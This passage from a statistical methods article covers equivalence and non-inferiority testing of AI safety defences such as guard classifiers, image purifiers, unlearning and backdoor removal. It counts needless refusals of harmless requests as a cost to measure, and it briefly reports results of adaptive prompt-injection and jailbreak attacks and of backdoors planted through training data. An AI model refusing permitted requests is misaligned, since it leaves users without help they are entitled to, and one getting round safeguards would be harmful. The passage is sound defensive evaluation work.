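The margins, fixed before the test runs, were 0.01 for AUROC (the probability that the guard scores a harmful text above a harmless one) and 2 points for the rates:

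| Measure | Items | Change | 95% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1,500 | −0.010 | −0.041 to +0.021 | 0.01 |
| Harmful items caught | 801 | −0.1 points | −5.0 to +4.8 | 2 points |
| False alarms on XSTest | 75 | −2.7 points | −11.1 to +5.4 | 2 points |
| False alarms on OR-Bench-hard | 400 | +0.25 points | −6.6 to +7.1 | 2 points |
| False alarms on text with form-like labels | 500 | 0.0 points | −3.0 to +3.0 | 2 points |

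No observed deterioration exceeded its margin, but every interval included deteriorations larger than the margin. Kanwat was therefore right to report that the test had not established non-inferiority, and to list the predictions as "not confirmed", separately from those the data refuted.

The intervals were wider than necessary because Kanwat used unpaired intervals for these measures, even though both guards judged the same items. On the 500 labelled texts, each guard raised false alarms 5.8% of the time. A paired 95% interval for the difference would have stayed within 2 points of zero if the guards had disagreed on no more than about 26 texts. That seems plausible, because the new guard was trained to copy the old one's scores on ordinary content. But this can't be checked from the saved results, which don't include item-by-item scores for that content.

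Pairing would not have helped with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because 75 prompts are too few for a 2-point margin. Even if the guards had agreed on every prompt, the 95% score interval would have extended 4.9 points on either side of zero. Ruling out a 2-point rise takes at least 189 prompts with no disagreements. The prediction covered all three false-alarm sets, so including XSTest, the smallest, made it almost impossible to confirm.

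By contrast, a larger AUROC test with the same estimate would still have failed, because the observed loss of 0.010 was already at the margin.

A developer can check beforehand whether a harmless defence could pass an equivalence test by comparing two independent estimates of accuracy without the defence. *Illusion* (2026), which studies a defence that hides how agents in a multi-agent system are connected, did this with ten runs per estimate. The 95% interval for the difference extended at most 3.2 points either side, so a margin of 5 points was achievable.

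This no-effect control is a good check on the size of a test but a poor basis for choosing the margin. *Illusion* justifies its 5-point margin on the grounds that it exceeds the noise. For the smaller set of tasks used in development, where intervals were about 1.8 times as wide, the margin doubled to 10 points.

Some defence studies apply their limit to the observed value instead of its interval. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tested a defence for models that anyone can download and modify. If someone removes a defended model's safety training, the model gives harmful instructions that contain serious errors. Seven of eight models met the registered criteria for effectiveness and for usefulness on benign requests, but for two of the seven, the interval for the benign result extended past the limit. A defence that reduces usefulness by exactly the limit would pass a check on the observed value about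 half the time, but would pass a one-sided test at most 5% of the time.

### Ruling out only a large loss

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) did find equivalence, but with a wide equivalence margin. They studied purifiers, which protect a model from images that an attacker has subtly altered. A purifier adds random noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. This process can also destroy details that the protected model needs.

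Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy lost on unaltered images from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They repeated their main tests on images that they had not used during development, with the Holm correction. The tests confirmed that two purifiers, SSNI and DiffCAP, cost less than 8 points and that a third, DC-R, cost more than 20. These were the losses on the new images:

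| Purifier | Questions | Accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP | 250 | −0.1 | −2.0 to +1.7 |
| SSNI | 250 | 2.1 | −0.5 to +4.8 |
| DC-4 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.0 to 7.9 |
| DC-R | 1,000 | 41.5 | 38.3 to 44.6 |

A positive number here means a loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention for Δ. DC-R and DC-4 use the same purification method, but DC-R first shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable.

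"Less than 8 points" is a weak claim about ordinary accuracy. DC-4 would also pass a single test with that margin, although it very probably lowers accuracy by at least 4 points. The intervals support the more precise claims that SSNI would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points but not 4, and that DiffCAP would pass with a margin of 2. The claim that DC-R lowers accuracy by more than 20 points is much more useful, because a loss that large rules out the defence for almost any product that reads text.

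As with Yuan's extraction task, the result depends on how the researchers scored the outputs. Purification is random, so the same image can produce different answers. On the development images, DC-4 lost 4.0 points when the agent took the majority answer from 20 attempts and 10.8 points when the score was the average over four attempts. A loss of 10.8 points could not pass an equivalence test with a margin of 8.

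The loss in accuracy also depends on the task. On web-shop pages, where the agent picks a product from five photographs, DC-R lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on new pages, while SSNI and DiffCAP showed no average loss. DiffCAP showed no average loss partly because it changed little. Under the strongest attacks on these pages, the agent was right 39.2% of the time with DiffCAP and 83.2% with DC-4.

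Lin and colleagues also ran a two-sided equivalence test with bounds of ±5 points, and it passed. The test compared accuracy under attack for two versions of DC-4, so it gives no evidence about the effect on ordinary accuracy.

### When no comparison passes

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, studied unlearning, the attempt to remove particular material from a trained model. They trained a small Llama model on passages from old Dutch literature, in English and modern Dutch translations, and then trained it to forget some of the works and keep the rest.

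Nine measures compared the model's output with the original text of the works it was supposed to keep, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three measured overlap in wording, and an AI judge scored the other six, such as plot and narrative voice. The equivalence bounds were ±0.1, about half a step on the judge's five-level scale. None of the 18 comparisons between the model before and after unlearning (nine measures in each of two languages) passed the equivalence test.

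Scharrenberg and Sun describe this as a rejection of equivalence, but a failed TOST does not show that the models differ. They also cite these results as evidence that the unlearned model differs from the original model, which had not learned any of the passages. But the published table compares the unlearned model with the model that had learned them, so it can't support that conclusion.

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control with a margin of 3 points, uses a better rule. Two methods are equivalent if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies between -3 and +3 points. They differ by more than the margin if the whole interval lies outside that range, and any other result is inconclusive.

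The published p-values allow a rough version of this classification. Every score fell, so each TOST p-value comes from the loss test. Subtracting it from 1 gives the p-value for the opposite claim, that the score fell by more than 0.1. Three comparisons reach the 5% level on this reversed test:

| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning | TOST p | Reversed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, English | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
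| Exact wording, Dutch | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU), English | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The other 15 are inconclusive, and these three would not be significant after a Holm correction for 18 tests. In one of the inconclusive tests, the judge's average score for English world-building fell from 0.98 to 0.89 with a TOST p-value of 0.30, so the true drop could be smaller or larger than 0.1.

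The tests also had little power. The differences and p-values imply standard errors that are typically about 0.06, so a 90% interval would extend about 0.1 either side of the estimate. Many of the comparisons were therefore very unlikely to pass even if unlearning had changed nothing. Using ordinary paired tests, Scharrenberg and Sun found significant declines on many of the retained-work measures. This suggests that unlearning weakened material the model was supposed to keep, but for most measures the evidence does not show whether the change was larger than the margin.

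### Passed tests on benign accuracy are rare

Few studies have preregistered equivalence bounds, in percentage points, for a safety defence's effect on benign accuracy and then found that the effect falls within them. This seems to be because few researchers run such tests, so the scarcity of passing results is not evidence that defences usually reduce accuracy.

The use of TOST is new even in neighbouring fields. Yuan knew of no earlier study of this kind of preference training that used preregistered TOST as its main test of a model's abilities. Habbati and colleagues wrote in 2026 that unlearning researchers did not appear to have used TOST for equivalence claims, and usually called results "similar" after just looking at them.

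Some defence researchers avoid claiming equivalence because they lack the data to support it. *TARE* (2026) measures the side effects of defences against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. It notes that a claim of no change would need an equivalence bound. With only five training seeds, it instead reports that its test did not reject the hypothesis of no change. However, two of its registered predictions of little or no change required only a small observed difference and an interval that included zero, and noisy data make the second condition easier to meet.

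The results closest to showing equivalence all have a serious weakness. Shihab and his co-authors tested a guard for tool calls that technically met a 10-point margin set in advance, but they rejected the conclusion of equivalence because they had only 15 tasks. Bhowmik's reranker met a margin of ±5 points, but only in a calculation made afterwards. The purifiers SSNI and DiffCAP passed a corrected test on new images, but the margin was 8 points, which few users would consider negligible.

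DiffCAP comes closest to showing equivalence. Its 90% interval for the change in TextVQA accuracy, estimated from the published 95% interval, runs from about −1.7 to +1.5 points. That would fit inside equivalence bounds of ±2 points, but Lin and colleagues did not set those bounds in advance.

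## What a passed accuracy test leaves open

An equivalence test checks the average change in accuracy on one kind of question, against one comparison system. A defence can correctly pass the test and still harm some users, add to the losses from earlier defences, or fail to stop attacks.

### Losses concentrated in a few users

Suppose a developer tests an output filter on 2,000 questions, of which 100 are about medicines. The filter blocks 20 correct answers, all of them about medicines, and changes nothing else. Accuracy on medicine questions falls by 20 points, but overall accuracy falls by only 1 point, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to −0.6. That interval lies well within bounds of ±2 points, so the filter passes the test despite the large loss on medicine questions.

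*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) shows a milder version of this pattern. It describes HERALD, a guard that looks for harmful intent in a language model's internal computations. The paper reports false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts, but this is an average over seven sets of prompts. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that HERALD flagged in five of those sets, for each model it was attached to.

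| Model | Alpaca (general instructions) | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K and Codex (maths and code) | Average of all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.4% |
| OLMo2 7B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.1% |

With a limit of 2%, the average is acceptable for all four models, but the rate on Alpaca is not acceptable for any of them. Alpaca is probably the closest of these sets to what people ask a general assistant.

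The remedy is to test important groups of questions separately, although the results are less precise. A group with 5% of the questions has a confidence interval about 4.5 times as wide as the full set's. With a discordance rate of 6.2% and no change in accuracy, the 90% interval extends 0.9 points either side of zero for 2,000 questions and 4.1 points for 100. A defence would almost never pass at a margin of ±2 points on the smaller group. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,330 questions from that group, which means collecting 26,600 if the developer samples ordinary traffic at random. Collecting extra questions from the group directly requires far fewer, and the developer can then weight each group by its share of real traffic when calculating the overall Δ.

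A small group of questions can still be enough to detect a large loss. In the medicine example, 100 questions give an interval from about −27 to −13 points, which clearly shows harm. A developer with many groups could set a wider bound for each, such as ±5 points, which takes about 210 questions per group. Passing that test would rule out severe losses in those groups, but it would not show that their accuracy is unchanged.

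The harmed group may also be one that nobody thought to list. The filter in the running example lost 70 right answers, which is few enough to read in full. If the losses were spread evenly, a topic with 5% of the questions would account for three or four of them. If it accounted for 20, it would be worth testing separately on new questions.

### Small losses that add up

Biocreep, the build-up of small losses across successive defences, can happen even when every test is large. If five defences each lower accuracy by 1 point and the developer compares each version only with the one before, using 20,000 questions and bounds of ±2 points, all five will almost certainly pass. Comparing each version with the original undefended system would stop the series early, because the second defence brings the total loss to 2 points and would pass at most 5% of the time.

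The total can also be worse than the separate results suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old language model. They estimated from tests of each safeguard alone that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%, possibly because some safeguards change the prompt that later ones read. The rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the test requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, but the 23-point gap is still a good reason to test the assembled system.

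Drug trials have the same weakness when each one compares a new drug only with the previous one. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, therefore recommends basing margins at least partly on the original trials against a placebo. Developers of AI defences can fix the problem more easily, because they can usually switch the defences off and run the undefended system again.

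The evidence on whether biocreep is common in medicine is mixed. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) found it rare in simulations, except when the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) found that new treatments were slightly better than the old ones on average across 63 registered trials.

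Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate what would happen if 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard one. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse. If only half of new treatments were worse, the average chance was 36%. This risk therefore depends heavily on how good the candidate treatments are before testing.

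Drug companies try to make better drugs, and their successes offset small losses from other drugs. But a safety filter that can only block answers never raises accuracy, so a series of such filters has no gains to offset its losses.

A fixed baseline does not solve everything. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving updates to medical software. One rule compared each update with the first approved model, and another compared it with the latest. In their simulations, biocreep regularly occurred under simple rules that did not control errors across the whole series of tests.

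Repeated attempts make it more likely that a defence that lowers accuracy too much will pass. If a developer tests 20 versions that each lower accuracy by exactly the margin, using new questions each time, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues designed rules that limit the expected number of bad approvals over the whole series and test only on newly collected data. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the earlier guarantees hold only if the population stays the same. They may therefore not hold for an AI system, whose users can change what they ask from month to month.

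An old baseline also becomes too easy to match as the model improves. If an upgrade raises accuracy by 6 points and new defences then lower it by 5, the product is still more accurate than last year's undefended system. The "original undefended system" should therefore be the current model with every defence switched off. Comparing each version with its predecessor still helps show which defence caused a loss.

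### The wrong comparison system

*TARE* shows how much the choice of comparison system can matter when testing defences that remove backdoors from image classifiers. BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, measures how much accuracy a poisoned model loses when such a defence is applied. *TARE* adds a twin, a model trained with the same recipe and random seed but with too few poisoned images (usually ten) to install the backdoor, and runs the same defence on it.

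These are the average losses for four defences, in percentage points, over 11 pairs of models:

| Defence | Accuracy lost by the poisoned model | Accuracy lost by the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

At a margin of 2 points, SAU would pass on the poisoned model, where the 95% interval for the accuracy loss is 1.1 to 1.7 points, but fail on the clean twin, where it is 2.3 to 3.1 points. The twin's result matters more to a developer who runs SAU as a precaution, because that developer's model is probably clean. If 1% of models had backdoors, the average loss from using SAU on every model would be 0.99 × 2.70 + 0.01 × 1.39 = 2.69 points.

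SAU retrains a model and brings it to roughly the same accuracy wherever it started. The poisoned models start about 2 points below their twins, so they lose less accuracy.

*TARE* also found that some of the starting accuracies were unnaturally low. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, a setting meant to reduce the learning rate during training never took effect, so the models were undertrained. Defences that retrain the model then made up for some of the missing training and appeared to raise accuracy. For the WaNet attack, three such defences raised the accuracy of clean twins by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points when the setting was corrected.

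Of the 48 defence papers that *TARE* examined, two relied on the undertrained models to claim that their defence did not reduce accuracy. One of them reported that its method, CGD, improved accuracy by 3.4% for WaNet. When *TARE* reran CGD, the clean twin also gained 2.4 points, but with the setting corrected it lost 0.4 points.

Safety training for language models could produce the same illusion. If the training data mix ordinary examples with safety examples, the ordinary ones may raise accuracy and offset a loss caused by the safety ones. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, a developer needs a control model given the same amount of training without them. For a claim about the net effect on users, the right baseline is the model from before the training. Neither comparison works if the models also differ in some unrelated way, as with the model swap in *The Price of Safety*.

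One comparison shows why *TARE* was cautious about claims of no change. For an attack called BPP, defended models ended up 0.57 points below a properly trained clean model with the faulty setting and 0.89 points below it with the corrected one. The difference is 0.32 points, but *TARE* calls this only "a non-rejection at five seeds". Treating the two groups of five models as independent gives a rough 90% interval of 0.0 to 0.6 points for the difference. Because this interval extends beyond the ±0.5 margin, the data cannot establish that the setting makes less than half a point of difference.

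### Outcomes other than accuracy

Benchmark accuracy can stay the same while a product becomes slower, costs more to run or refuses more harmless requests. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring a defence's success against attacks, the delay and memory use it adds, and the share of harmless queries it blocks. Developers should also measure the quality of open-ended answers and the number of tokens used, which largely determines the price of each answer.

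Ordinary benchmarks contain few questions likely to cause needless refusals. XSTest supplies such questions, for example how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guard called Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.80% of these prompts, and concludes that Arbiter does not tend to refuse too much. Without a limit set in advance, that conclusion is a matter of opinion, because 4.80% may be acceptable for a product whose users rarely write such prompts and too high for a service that helps system administrators.

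Each outcome therefore needs its own margin, in its own unit. Since only a deterioration matters, non-inferiority tests are usually enough. The limits in this table are invented examples:

| Outcome | What to compare | Limit on the deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | Share of requests refused | 0.2 points more |
| Delay | Median response time, and the time that 95% of responses meet | 10% longer for each |
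| Cost | Tokens per request | 5% more |
| Open-ended quality | Blind choices between pairs of answers | A net loss of 3 in every 100 pairs |

A margin that suits accuracy can be much too wide for refusals. The 0.38-point rise in refusals that frustrated Anthropic's users would easily fit inside ±2 points. A limit of 0.2 points allows 2,000 extra refusals per million requests. With the score method, ruling out an increase that large takes about 1,350 harmless requests, even if the defence causes no new refusals.

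Delay needs two limits, one on the average and one on the slowest responses, because a few very slow responses can barely change the average. A guard that adds 0.2 seconds to 98% of responses and 10 seconds to the other 2% raises the average by only about 0.4 seconds.

To test open-ended quality, judges can compare the two systems' answers without knowing which system wrote which. The developer can use the same formulas as for accuracy by scoring each pair −1 if the defended answer is worse, 0 for a tie and +1 if it is better. Accuracy scores are a poor substitute because a compressed model can have the same score as the original while giving different answers. The judges also need clear instructions about format, because a strict scoring rule can make a harmless change of format look like a loss of quality.

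A joint claim that none of these outcomes got worse needs no correction for multiple tests, but each test needs high power, as when testing accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Questions that never trigger the defence

A defence that does nothing on the test questions will normally pass, as two defences in *The Price of Safety* would have done in a large enough test. HERALD flagged no maths or coding prompts. A developer who tested it only on GSM8K would find no accuracy loss from false alarms and would miss the 3% to 6% of general instructions that it flags.

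If a filter changes an answer only when it intervenes, the loss of accuracy can't exceed the intervention rate. Suppose it intervenes on 4 of 2,000 test questions and turns three right answers wrong. The loss is 0.15 points, well inside a margin of ±2 points. If the filter intervenes on 4% of real requests, and three in four interventions again turn a right answer wrong, the product will lose 3 points of accuracy. Four interventions are far too few to estimate the damage reliably, but such a low count is enough to show that the test had little bearing on the product.

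Setting the filter's threshold on another set of harmless text doesn't guarantee a low intervention rate either. Alotaibi and Ahmed set four of their safeguards to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, but the rate differed on other collections of harmless prompts.

A developer should therefore report how often the defence intervened on the test set, how many of those interventions turned a right answer wrong, and how often the defence intervenes on real traffic. The developer can measure the last figure without affecting users by running the defence in the background. Safety training has no visible interventions to count, so the closest equivalent is the share of answers that changed. If the test set triggers the defence too rarely, the developer can add harmless questions that trigger it and weight the results to match real traffic.

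### Protection under attack

Equivalent accuracy on ordinary questions is no evidence that a defence stops attacks. A filter that never intervenes leaves accuracy unchanged and stops no attacks. Showing that a defence protects the model requires a separate test for improvement, in which the null hypothesis is that the defence reduces successful attacks by less than some worthwhile amount.

Suppose the developer decides in advance that the defence must reduce the attack success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Of 200 attacks, 80 succeed without the defence. The defence stops 52 of these, but two attacks that had failed now succeed, so 30 succeed with it. The reduction is 25 points, with a 90% interval from about 20 to 30, so the defence passes.

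How well a defence appears to work depends on the attacks used to test it. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard, a classifier that detects prompt injections, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed list, but 28.0% succeeded when the attacker could revise them after seeing which ones worked. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a guard model cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%, but a different method succeeded in 19% of attempts with a thirtieth of the search budget. For five of the other six safeguards, the success rate under the first attack stayed within the undefended system's margin of error. These results neither show that those five work nor prove that they are useless.

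Feng and colleagues offer a sensible way to combine the tests. Their rule accepts an update to medical software if it is non-inferior on every outcome and superior on at least one. For a safety defence, the developer should specify in advance that the superior outcome must be protection against attacks. Otherwise, a defence that stopped no attacks could be accepted because it made the answers slightly shorter and cheaper.
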